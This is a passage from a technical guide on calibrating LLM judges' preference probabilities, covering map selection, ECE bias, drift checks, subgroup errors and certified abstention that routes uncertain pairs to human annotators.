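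Li's comparison does use pairs, from four benchmarks with known winners, but its results are hard to trust. The probabilities came from panels of 38 to 174 judges. Isotonic regression had a log loss of 0.001 on every benchmark, the lowest value Li's clipping allows. Li attributes this to overfitting, but an overfitted map should do badly on pairs kept out of the fit. Li's preferred map, a regularised form of beta calibration, also raised accuracy on one benchmark from 74% to almost 100%. The coding problem from the previous section is a likely explanation. If the correct response is always coded as 1, a map can score perfectly by predicting 1 for every pair, whatever the judges' output.

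The same coding error would be easy to spot in preference data. If two annotators disagree on 25% of pairs, no map can have an expected log loss below about 0.35 on individual choices, so a held-out loss near zero means something is wrong with the labels.

### Choosing a map

The number of labels determines which maps are worth comparing. The ranges below rest on the calculations above, not on experiments with preference judges:

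| Human labels | Maps to compare |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | Temperature with a prior, without a comparison |
| 50 to 300 | Temperature, with and without a ceiling |
| 300 to 1,000 | The same, plus repaired isotonic regression if the judge uses only a few confidence levels |
| More than 1,000 | Temperature, temperature with a ceiling, and repaired isotonic regression |

A reliability diagram of agreement against confidence narrows the choice further. If agreement climbs steadily but stays below the diagonal, a temperature will probably be enough. If it levels off, a ceiling is worth trying. Isotonic regression suits a judge whose agreement rates follow no simple curve and that states only a few confidence values, such as 70, 85 and 95, because each value then has many labels.

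If agreement falls as confidence rises, no non-decreasing map can correct the ranking. In the previous section's reversed example (88% agreement at 0.90, 75% at 0.99), isotonic regression assigns 0.815 to both groups. Its log loss is 0.48, lower than the 0.53 from the best temperature, but every pair now gets the same label, so the developer should look for a better readout.

A diagram can also look good because opposite errors cancel. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) simulated three groups of inputs whose true log-odds were one lower than, equal to, or one higher than the model's. At a confidence of 0.80, the true rates would be 0.60, 0.80 and 0.92. If the groups are the same size, these rates average 0.77, close to the 0.80 on the diagonal. Isotonic regression can't correct this, because its only input is the confidence. The researchers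 found such differences in many but not all of their tests on 12 language models. If the errors differ between, say, coding and creative writing prompts, fitting a separate temperature to each type will help more than a more flexible curve.

The developer should use cross-validated log loss to choose between the remaining maps. ECE is a poor criterion, as Park and colleagues also note, because a constant prediction can score zero. The developer fits every map on the same folds and makes all repairs inside each fold, since a single soft label of 0 or 1 that contradicts the human label would make the loss infinite. For each held-out pair, the developer subtracts one map's loss from the other's. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N. If the more flexible map's average advantage is smaller than one standard error, the simpler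 map is the better choice.

On the 200 labels from the previous section, matching both groups exactly, as isotonic regression would, lowers the log loss by 0.0007 compared with the temperature, with a standard error of 0.0027. Even on the data used for fitting, this improvement is too small to justify the steps. For the judge whose agreement levels off, adding a ceiling lowers the log loss by 0.021 per pair, which would exceed one standard error with about 110 labels and two with about 430.

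## Checking the corrected probabilities, and where they stop holding

A calibration map that fits the human sample well may do worse on other pairs. The developer has to test it on labelled pairs that were not used to fit it, and test it again when the prompts, the responses or the judge change. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the obvious statistic for these tests, but with a few hundred labels, chance can account for most of its value.

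### The ECE of a perfect judge

Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated, people agree with it about 80% of the time, and 200 test labels fall evenly into ten bins. The observed agreement rate in each bin of 20 labels has a standard deviation of about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or 0.089. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed rates, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation. The judge's ECE therefore averages about 0.07, although the true value is zero.

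With N labels spread evenly over B bins and a typical agreement rate of q, a calibrated judge has

expected ECE ≈ √(2 B q(1 − q) / (π N)).

| Test labels | Ten bins | Five bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.071 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

(If the ten bins have equal width between 0 and 1, the five-bin column is the relevant one, because confidence never falls below 0.5.)

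With 200 labels and ten bins, about 95% of samples from the perfect judge would give an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. A judge that was wrong by 5 points in every bin would average 0.082, which is too close to the perfect judge's 0.071 to tell the two apart. The bias also favours judges that don't discriminate between pairs. If a judge reports 0.80 on every pair, all 200 labels share one bin and the expected ECE is only 0.023.

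A developer reporting expected calibration error (ECE) can simulate the range of values that chance alone would produce if the corrected probabilities were true. The developer draws a thousand sets of random outcomes from those probabilities and computes the ECE of each set. A measured ECE inside the simulated range is no evidence of miscalibration.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) measures calibration without bins. It sorts the pairs by predicted probability, keeps a running sum of each outcome minus its prediction, and takes the range the sum covers. It then divides this range by √(Σ p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the final sum if the judge is calibrated. By a random-walk approximation, a calibrated judge scores about 1.6 on average and exceeds 2.5 about one time in twenty. The paper counts only scores above 4.71 as strong evidence of miscalibration, a threshold that a calibrated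 judge would exceed about one time in 100,000.

### Comparing held-out losses

Log loss and the Brier score don't have this upward bias on held-out pairs. They are also more useful, because they can be used to test whether the corrected probabilities predict people's choices better than the raw judge does, and better than a constant baseline that gives the judge's favoured response the average agreement rate on every pair. Soft labels that don't predict better than this baseline contain no useful information beyond the judge's verdicts.

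The developer compares the map with both alternatives using the same cross-validation and per-pair loss differences as when choosing between maps. In each fold, the constant is the average agreement rate on the four parts used for fitting. To get a bootstrap interval, the developer draws as many prompts as the sample contains, at random with replacement, and averages the loss differences over their pairs. The developer repeats this 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. If a few annotators supplied most of the labels, the developer should resample annotators as well as prompts.

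The 200 labels used earlier to fit a temperature show what to expect. People agreed with 75 of 100 verdicts at a confidence of 0.90 and 88 of 100 at 0.99:

| Probabilities | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.608 | 0.164 |
| Constant, 0.815 | 0.479 | 0.151 |
| Temperature, T = 2.20 | 0.465 | 0.147 |

These losses are measured on the fitting data. Cross-validation would add about 0.005 to the log loss of both the constant and the temperature, since each has one fitted number, so the difference between them would hardly change. The temperature lowers the raw judge's log loss by 0.143, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24. It improves on the constant by 0.014, with an interval of −0.015 to 0.042. Most of the benefit comes from correcting the average level of confidence, and this test would need about 850 labels to show that the remaining improvement is real.

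The judge's ranking may still be useful. The agreement rates at the two confidence levels differ by 13 points, with a standard error of 5.4. Comparing these rates directly is a more sensitive test of ranking than the log loss, because a few confident mistakes add a lot of noise to the log loss. The comparison and the log loss are both worth reporting.

### A published result that a constant could match

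Li's study of judge panels shows why the comparison should include the constant. Li tests whether a developer with many judges should keep only the most accurate ones or calibrate the whole panel, using four benchmarks of 350 to 2,985 pairs. The pairs are randomly split 100 times, with half used for fitting and half for testing. Each judge's vote is weighted by the log-odds of its accuracy on the fitting half, so a judge that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. Li sums the weighted votes to get a logit, converts it to a probability, and corrects that probability with beta calibration.

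In principle, weak judges are worth keeping. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a negative weight reverses its vote. Only a judge that is right exactly 50% of the time adds nothing. Li proves that adding a judge can never raise the lowest achievable log loss if every judge's reliability is known. With few labels, though, the weights are uncertain, so the case for keeping weak judges depends on the experiments.

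Before calibration, the five most accurate judges did better on JudgeBench than the full panel of 38, with 79.3% accuracy against 73.9% and a log loss of 0.589 against 1.224. After beta calibration, the full panel had a slightly lower log loss than the top five, 0.016 against 0.019. The full panel also needed fewer labels on RewardBench, where it reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five best judges needed more than 300.

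Losses this low are hard to believe. A simple majority vote on JudgeBench picks the correct response on 70.4% of pairs, yet its log loss after beta calibration is 0.023. Each pair where the probability favours the wrong response has a log loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, so the calibrated vote can be wrong on at most 0.023 / 0.693 = 3.3% of pairs. In a test half of 175 pairs, that is at most about six mistakes, compared with 52 for the uncalibrated vote.

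This map's only input is the share of judges voting for a response. If the correct response is as likely to be coded 0 as 1, pairs with the same vote share will include wins for both sides, and no function of the share can separate them. With one-sided coding, the correct response has the same code in every pair, so the map doesn't need to separate them.

Several details in the appendix point to this one-sided coding:

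- The calibrated majority vote has an accuracy of 100% on both JudgeBench and RewardBench.
- After calibration, the panel's probabilities fall into just three bins, all above 0.8. With two-sided coding, about half of the probabilities should be below 0.5.
- For the judges added to the benchmarks, the study randomised the order of the responses but then scored each verdict as correct or incorrect. In a table of such scores, the true label is 1 in every row.

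The label-budget curve looks suspicious too. These are the log losses on JudgeBench for the full panel:

| Map | 20 labels | 30 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 0.567 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.549 |
| Platt scaling | 1.230 | 1.230 | 1.230 |

Li attributes the drop at 30 labels to having enough data to determine beta calibration's three parameters. But with 20 labels, beta calibration and temperature scaling have identical losses on all four benchmarks, which suggests that the code uses temperature scaling below 30 labels and then switches to beta calibration. A working Platt fit should not stay at a loss of 1.230, because a slope and intercept of zero would give every pair a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. Standard logistic-regression software gives an error when every label is the same, and a program that then fell back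 on the raw probabilities would produce the Platt row.

One-sided coding is an inference, because the paper doesn't report how often each label value occurs. The paper's check with random labels couldn't reveal the problem, because random labels contain both values. That check gave a log loss of 0.70 to 0.75, about the same as guessing. Swapping the two responses in a random half of the pairs and rerunning the experiment would settle the question.

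Until someone does that, the calibrated results give no reason to keep weak judges, and the uncalibrated results support selecting the better ones. A developer with several judges can decide whether to include one by checking whether adding it lowers the cross-validated log loss on human labels.

### When the pairs change

Cross-validation only tests a map on pairs like those used to fit it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a preprint from the company FuturixAI, tests maps on kinds of task they weren't fitted to. Its judges read a single response and give the probability that the final answer is correct, so the results concern correctness rather than preference.

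They compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. One is an ordinary judge read through its token probabilities. The other is what they call a decision model, trained to return a probability for each of several named options. They averaged both judges over the order of the options and fitted Platt scaling to each on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems. They then applied the two maps, unchanged, to 1,024 answers in each of four other domains. The table gives ECE:

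| Domain | Answers correct | Token judge, raw | Token judge, maths map | Decision model, raw | Decision model, maths map | Decision model, 100 local labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 0.133 | 0.062 | 0.084 | 0.048 | not reported |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 0.094 | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.074 | not reported |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 50% | 0.199 | 0.300 | 0.086 | 0.075 | not reported |
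| Graduate science (GPQA) | 39% | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 60% | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 |

The map halved the token judge's ECE on mathematics but raised it in the other four domains. The rise on IFEval was large, but the other three were small enough to treat with caution, since chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.035 with this many answers. The decision model's map helped in every domain. Agnihotri and Kapoor report refitting it on 100 local labels in two domains, which helped further in both. On code, the refit was better in 19 of 20 random splits. They don't report a refit for the token judge.

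The intercept is a likely cause of the token judge's failure. Only 36% of the mathematics answers were correct, and the judge's fitted intercept of −0.80 turns a raw probability of 0.50 into 0.31. That is too low wherever correct answers are more common, unless the raw probabilities there are too high. A preference map can't fail this way, because requiring the two responses' probabilities to add up to 1 removes the intercept. But its temperature can be wrong for the new pairs if people's choices there are harder to predict.

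Some errors occur because the judge lacks necessary information. When the decision model gave a probability above 0.9, the answer was correct 87–94% of the time on mathematics, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, but only 74% of the time on code. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that reading code without running it can't reveal an edge case that fails a hidden test. A preference judge comparing two programs has the same limitation.

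Calibration can also fail within a single domain as the problems get harder. In a reinforcement-learning run on mathematics problems that the trained model mostly failed, the decision model's average probability was 0.28, but 17% of the answers were correct. For preferences, the equivalent would be a pool of pairs that are closer in quality. As a chatbot improves, its responses may become more alike, so people agree with the judge less often and the old temperature leaves the soft labels too extreme.

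### Errors hidden inside subgroups

Even if the mix of pairs stays the same, opposite errors on different kinds of pair can cancel in the overall agreement rate, as in the simulated groups described earlier. Suppose a map gives 0.80 to 200 test pairs and people agree with the judge on 160 of them, which matches the map exactly. In 140 of the pairs the judge favoured the longer response, and people agreed with it on 105, or 75%. In the other 60 it favoured the shorter response, and people agreed on 55, or 92%. If both true rates were 0.80, the 17-point difference would have a standard error of 6.2 points, so the difference is probably real.

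The correct reward margins would be 1.10 when the longer response wins and 2.40 when the shorter one does. The map sets both to 1.39, so the reward model would learn to overvalue length.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* treats biases of position, length and model family as calibration errors within groups. It tests its correction on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 response pairs, two of which consist of votes by chatbot users. The judge states its confidence in words. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the difference between the two lists represents the pair. An algorithm called MCGrad then looks for groups of pairs where the judge's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, without needing the groups to be defined in advance, and corrects those probabilities.

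The median reduction in group error relative to the raw judge was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Giving the algorithm each pair's group cut the length error by a further 32% on average. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points over the raw judge, because a group correction can reverse a verdict, and log loss fell by about 24%. Any map fitted to human labels would account for some of that fall, since the raw judge used none. But the method also had lower group error than ordinary calibration methods in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

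The gains were largest on the largest datasets. The remaining position error was 2.8% on the dataset with 73,900 pairs and 13.4% on the one with 709, although part of the 13.4% is probably sampling noise. According to the paper, its guarantees become weaker for rare groups.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also look for unknown groups by averaging the judge's errors over similar inputs. In their simulation with three groups and 10,000 examples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. These averages are noisier when an input has fewer labelled neighbours, and a human sample of 300 leaves very few, so it is better to name a few groups in advance.

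Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, build group temperatures into the Bradley-Terry model itself. They sort preference labels by the values behind them, using annotators' written reasons, an expert list of values or annotators' backgrounds. For a label from group g, the model is

P(A beats B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / u(g)),

where u(g) is a temperature learned for that group. (The scores r also depend on the group.) They learn these temperatures while training the whole model, and one of their datasets has about 169,000 pairs.

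A developer who wants soft labels for a randomly chosen person has to average the groups' probabilities. If half the population would choose A with probability 0.90 and the other half with probability 0.60, the label is 0.75.

With a few hundred labels, separate temperatures are unreliable, so the developer should shrink each one towards a common value T₀. The prior introduced earlier for very small samples does this if it is centred on T₀ and applied to each group. Its standard deviation, s, is then the plausible spread of the groups' temperatures on a log scale. For the judge fitted earlier, a spread of 0.5 carried as much information as 13 labels. A spread of 0.3 carries as much as 13 × (0.5/0.3)², or 36. A group with n labels therefore moves about n / (n + 36) of the way from log T₀ to its own log temperature. In this invented example, T₀ is 2.2 and turns a raw probability of 0.99 into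 0.89:

| Type of prompt | Labels | Own temperature | Shrunk temperature | 0.99 becomes, own | 0.99 becomes, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 180 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Creative writing | 90 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Code | 30 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Thirty labels are too few to justify 0.97 on code, but they suggest the judge is more reliable there than elsewhere. The developer can choose s by cross-validated log loss, trying values such as 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6 as well as a single common temperature.

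A group can depend on whether the judge's favoured response is the longer one, but not on which response is called A. There should also be few groups, because among ten with no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Many available attributes don't matter. On six preference datasets, Li found no gain from weighting comparisons by signals such as annotators' proficiency in English.

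### When to check again

A small sample of new human labels can show whether an existing map still holds. Let q be the corrected confidence on each new pair. The test statistic is

(number of agreements − Σ q) / √(Σ q(1 − q)).

Suppose the developer collects 100 labels, half on pairs with a corrected confidence of 0.73 and half on pairs at 0.89. The map predicts 81 agreements, with a standard deviation of 3.8. If people agree with only 72 of the judge's verdicts, the statistic is −2.3, and the map needs refitting. A check of this size detects an 11-percentage-point fall in agreement about four times in five. With 400 labels, the check detects a fall of about 5 percentage points equally often.

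The right response depends on what changed. In the table, the policy is the chatbot whose responses the judge compares:

| What changed | What to do | New human labels |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, its prompt or its readout | Run the new judge on the existing human sample and refit | None, unless the old labels helped to choose the new set-up |
| The policy | Sample pairs of new responses and compute the statistic | 100, and about 200 more if it is beyond ±2 |
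| The mix of familiar prompt types | Reweight the existing labels to the new mix and refit | None, if every type has at least 50 |
| A new type of prompt | Fit a shrunk temperature for that type | 100 |
| The annotators or their instructions | Collect a new human sample, because the target has changed | 200 to 300 |
| Nothing known | Rerun about 50 stored pairs to detect an unannounced model update, then compute the statistic on new pairs | 100 per labelling round |

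The label counts are rules of thumb based on the sampling errors in this section, not on an experiment. The check should come before the judge labels the new pool, because replacing a reward model trained on bad labels costs far more than collecting 100 comparisons.

When a check fails, the developer can still use the old labels by refitting on the new ones with a prior centred on the old temperature. If the prior has a spread of 0.3, 100 new labels would have a weight of about 0.74. The developer should also keep the results of successive checks, because a slow drift may never cause any single check to fail. Three checks of equal size that each give −1.3 combine to −3.9 / √3, or −2.3.

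## Letting the judge abstain and sending pairs to humans

A calibration map can lower a judge's confidence on a doubtful pair, but it doesn't reveal which response people prefer. The developer can therefore have the judge label a pair only if its confidence reaches a set cut-off, and have people label the rest. The judge abstains on the pairs it leaves to people, and its coverage is the share of pairs it labels. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), the judge abstains by returning both responses as possibly preferred, and a person can then review the pair.

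The abstention rule depends only on how the pairs rank by confidence, so temperature scaling changes the value of the cut-off but not which pairs score above it.

### Certifying a cut-off

Jung and colleagues choose the cut-off so that the judge disagrees with people at a rate below a limit α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the human sample. For a given cut-off, they count the accepted pairs in the sample, n, and the disagreements among them, k. They compute the highest disagreement rate at which k or fewer disagreements in n pairs would still have probability δ. The cut-off passes if this upper bound is no higher than α.

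For a limit of 10% and a confidence of 95%, one preset cut-off needs these numbers:

| Disagreements found | Accepted pairs needed | Observed disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0% |
| 1 | 46 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 103 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 167 | 6.0% |

The first row follows from 0.9²⁹ = 0.047, which is just under 0.05. Unless the sample is large, the observed disagreement rate has to be well below the limit to pass, and a rate of 8% passes only with about 640 accepted pairs. Even a judge within the limit can easily fail a small test. If its true disagreement rate is 5%, it has a 23% chance of passing the test on 29 pairs, which allows no disagreements, and about a 59% chance of passing the test on 103. These counts exclude pairs below the cut-off, so if the judge accepts 40% of pairs, getting 103 accepted pairs takes a random sample of about 260.

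The developer rarely knows the right cut-off in advance. Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing, which tests cut-offs from highest to lowest, stops at the first failure and keeps the last cut-off that passed. For example, on the 200 labels used earlier to fit a temperature, the judge accepts 100 pairs at a cut-off of 0.99. People disagree with it on 12 of them, so the upper bound on the disagreement rate is 18.7%. At 0.90, the judge accepts all 200 pairs and people disagree on 37, which gives an upper bound of 23.6%.

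| Target agreement | Cut-off 0.99 | Cut-off 0.90 | Pairs the judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | passes | passes | all |
| 80% | passes | fails | half |
| 90% | fails | not tested | none |

Testing several cut-offs this way doesn't require a stricter test for each one, because the procedure can end on a bad cut-off only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has probability at most δ. If the developer tested 20 cut-offs separately and divided δ among them, each would need 57 pairs without a disagreement instead of 29. The sequence has to start at a cut-off that accepts enough pairs to pass. The developer can use the confidences, but not the human labels, to choose that starting point.

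The guarantee assumes that the human sample and the later pairs come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of this assumption by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and testing on responses from others. Coverage fell slightly, but the judge still met its target in more than 90% of runs. They didn't test a change in the kind of prompt, which may matter more.

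### Simulated annotators and a cascade of judges

Jung and colleagues measure confidence with what they call simulated annotators. They run the judge several times on each pair, usually five. Each run's prompt includes up to five example comparisons labelled by one human annotator, and the annotator changes from run to run. If each example has only one label, the runs use different sets of examples instead. The confidence is the average probability, across runs, of the response with the higher average.

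With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, this cut the ECE from 0.196 to 0.039 on summaries and from 0.217 to 0.095 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses. AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.755 on summaries and from 0.642 to 0.723 on AlpacaEval. Imitating real annotators explains only part of the improvement, because the ECE still fell to 0.079 and 0.113 when the researchers replaced the labels in the examples with random ones. Most of the improvement probably comes from averaging over varied prompts.

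A developer who has already run the judge in both orders may not need simulated annotators. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) compared simulated annotators with averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders, using two Qwen2.5 judges on three datasets. Averaging had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, with the largest gap being 0.809 against 0.627.

Jung and colleagues also arrange judges in a cascade. A cheap model sees each pair first, and a pair moves to a stronger model only if the cheap one's confidence is below its own cut-off. If the strongest model also falls short, the cascade abstains. The version they tested on summaries ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo, with 500 pairs for calibration and δ = 0.1. The next table gives averages over 1,000 random splits, taken from Jung and colleagues' conference submission:

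| Target agreement | Agreement reached | Lowest in any run | Coverage | Accepted pairs labelled by GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 70.5% | 96.0% | 6.1% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 79.1% | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 88.6% | 55.7% | 43.5% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 28.9% | 25.6% |

At the 90% target, 90.8% of runs succeeded, in line with δ. For comparison, the researchers used GPT-4-turbo alone with the lowest cut-off that gave 90% agreement on the calibration pairs, without an upper bound. This covered 57.7% of pairs, but only 47.5% of runs met the target. On Chatbot Arena, the cascade met an 85% target in 91% of runs and covered 63.2% of pairs. All these models are old, so the coverage figures are a poor guide to what a current judge could reach, but the statistical method doesn't depend on the model.

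### Later work on the guarantee

Jung and colleagues note that disagreement tends to rise as the cut-off falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, treat this as an assumption behind the guarantee and show cases where it fails, including GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. They replace the averaged confidence with a small neural network that takes the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples and learns to rank pairs where people agreed with the judge above pairs where they didn't. They trained it on about 3,000 extra examples per dataset, far more than most human samples contain.

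They tested both confidence measures in a cascade of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. The target was 85% agreement, and 90% of runs should have met it:

| Dataset | Coverage, simulated annotators | Runs meeting target | Coverage, learned ranking | Runs meeting target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
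| TL;DR summaries | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |

The learned ranking improved both numbers everywhere, but it still fell short of the promised 90% on two datasets. When the cascade used plain token probabilities on HH-RLHF, none of the 1,000 runs met the target.

A poor ranking is unlikely to explain failures that frequent, because the guarantee from fixed-sequence testing doesn't assume that agreement rises with confidence. If agreement dips at a high cut-off, the search stops early and loses coverage, but the limit on disagreement still holds. Random variation in the test pairs could account for some missed targets, but not for a thousand out of a thousand. Continuing the search past a failed cut-off would break the guarantee, and so could an error in combining the cut-offs of several judges. A developer should therefore check the finished procedure on held-out pairs.

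Badshah and colleagues drop the early stop. In their rule, each accepted pair in the human sample adds 1 − α to a running total if the judge was wrong and subtracts α if it was right. They choose the lowest cut-off at which the total is −1 or less. With a limit of 10%, ten correct verdicts and no mistakes are enough, compared with 29 above. The guarantee is weaker, because it limits the error averaged over possible human samples, so a particular sample can give a cut-off whose error exceeds the limit. In their tests at the 10% limit, the average error among accepted pairs was 9.7–9.9%, and coverage on Chatbot Arena was 43–58%.

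They state that the guarantee holds for any judge, as long as the calibration pairs and the new pairs are exchangeable (roughly, random draws from the same pool), but a simple case contradicts this. Suppose a judge is wrong on 25% of pairs at every level of confidence. In 5.6% of samples, its ten most confident verdicts will all be right, so the rule will accept a cut-off. The judge will then be wrong on 25% of the new pairs it decides. The rule is safer when errors fall steadily as confidence rises, which the developer can check on a reliability diagram.

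Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that a judge's confidence tracks agreement with people much less well when it must pick the best of more than two responses, especially with 20 candidates. They first make a shortlist that has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing the response people prefer, and then let the judge choose from it or abstain, with an error limit of ε. Overall agreement with people is then at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 81% if both limits are 10%. This result assumes that the shortlist misses the best response less often as confidence rises. For soft labels, comparing the responses two at a time avoids the problem.

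### When people agree less often than the guarantee demands

A judge agrees with a randomly chosen person most often by picking the option that most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer summary A, the judge can agree at most 70% of the time on that pair. Whether abstention can raise agreement across a dataset depends on how disagreement is distributed among the pairs.

Suppose two people agree on 75% of pairs, close to the rate in Lee and colleagues' summarisation data. If people split about 85 to 15 on every pair, a perfect judge would agree with a random person 85% of the time on any selection of pairs, so no cut-off could reach 90%. If people are instead unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, a perfect judge would score 75% overall but could reach 100% by abstaining on the evenly split pairs. When the target is unreachable, the procedure usually accepts nothing,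 as in the last row of the 200-label example.

On summaries, Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with the majority of several annotators, which is easier to achieve than agreement with one annotator. If people split 85 to 15 on every pair, a judge that always picks the more popular summary matches the majority of five annotators 97% of the time, but the soft label for one person's choice should still be 0.85.

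### A calibrated 0.5 can mean two things

A guarantee of agreement suits hard labels, where every wrong verdict is a wrong training target. With soft labels, an uncertain pair isn't necessarily a problem. If the corrected probability for two summaries is 0.5 and half of people prefer each one, 0.5 is the right label. But nearly everyone may prefer the same summary for a reason the judge can't detect, such as a factual error about the original post in the other one. The judge then picks the summary people prefer in half of such comparisons, so 0.5 is calibrated for these pairs too.

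*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption that one person's label is a random draw from the population's preferences. Under that assumption, a single vote on an evenly split pair replaces a correct 0.5 with 0 or 1. If a share q of people prefer A, the label 0.5 has a squared error of (q − 0.5)², and one vote has an expected squared error of q(1 − q). The vote is the better label only if more than about 85% of people would choose the same response.

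Combining the vote with the judge's probability is better than using either alone. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, treats the judge's prediction as worth a certain number of human labels, λ, called trust. If the judge gives A a probability p and v of n people vote for A, the combined label is

(λp + v) / (λ + n).

The uncertainty about one more person's vote then has two parts. Measured as variance, it is p(1 − p). Of this, p(1 − p) / (λ + 1) comes from the judge's ignorance of the true share, and the rest from human disagreement. (Lail mainly uses entropy, but variance gives simpler numbers.) With p = 0.5:

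| Trust λ | Label after one vote for A | Human disagreement | Judge's ignorance | Expected squared error removed by one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.238 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |

The total uncertainty is 0.25 in every row, so we can't tell the rows apart by the judge's confidence. But a vote is worth about 100 times as much in the first row as in the last.

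Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, each labelled by 100 people for how the two sentences were logically related. Each pair started with zero to ten known human labels, and each selection rule chose 10% of the pairs to get more labels. Choosing by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as choosing by ignorance, because the fitted trust in the judge was nearly the same for every pair, with each prediction counting as about five human labels.

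That result is of limited use for a fresh pool of preference pairs. When no pair has a human label and trust is the same for all of them, ranking by ignorance and ranking by total uncertainty give nearly the same order. The method helps only if the developer can find a signal that predicts where the judge should be trusted less. The judge's stated confidence is a poor signal. In a second experiment, Lail gave a judge written descriptions of weighted dice and asked it to predict the rolls. Its average stated confidence was 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 14.8 when its predictions were almost exactly right.

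### Telling split opinion from judge ignorance

Repeated human labels are the most direct way to tell whether people are split on a pair or only the judge is unsure. The developer takes pairs with corrected probabilities near 0.5 and has two people label each one. The two labelers will disagree on about half of the pairs if people are evenly split, and rarely if people are nearly unanimous. Under Lail's model the disagreement rate is 0.5λ / (λ + 1), where λ is the trust. The rate is 25% for a trust of 1, 40% for 4 and 48% for 20. With 50 pairs (100 labels), the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 25% from 48% but not 40% from 48%.

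This describes the uncertain pairs as a group. To pick out individual pairs, the developer needs other signals:

- Probabilities for A of 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other average to 0.5, as do two readings of 0.5. The reversal shows position bias, so a human label is more likely to help there.
- When judges from different model families confidently pick different responses, at least one of them is wrong about what most people prefer. If they all report values near 0.5, split opinion is more plausible, although judges trained on similar data can share a blind spot.
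- Extra information may settle the matter. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation before it lets the judge abstain. For a pair of programs, the developer could run the tests. Doubt that disappears with more information was ignorance.

No published work has tested any of these signals as a way to choose preference pairs for soft labels, so the developer should check them against the repeated labels. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* leaves subjective evaluation to future work.

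Jung and colleagues' data suggest that low confidence usually mixes the two causes. They collected three to five human labels for each pair in a set from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90% of a pair's labels favored the more popular response when the cascade gave a verdict, and 82% when it abstained. The judges therefore abstained more often on contested pairs. But with so few annotators, an average of 82% corresponds to a true split of roughly 75/25 or 80/20, so people had a clear preference on many of the pairs the judges were unsure about.

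People also have trouble with hard pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset curated by people and language models together, reports that even trained annotators often couldn't confidently choose between two responses. Annotators without a language model to help them check facts reproduced the verified labels less well than people and models together, especially on objective tasks. Annotators who receive the pairs the judge couldn't decide should have search tools and, where it matters, a way to run code.

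### Reward models trained on routed labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested the effect of routing on the reward model. They trained a reward model on hard labels from GPT-4o, which labelled every pair. They then sorted the pairs by reward margin, which is the reward for GPT-4o's choice minus the reward for the other response. A large positive margin means that the reward model's ranking matches the label. A margin near zero or below suggests a mistake or a pair without a clear winner. They reversed the labels with the most negative margins without human review and sent the next group of pairs to people.

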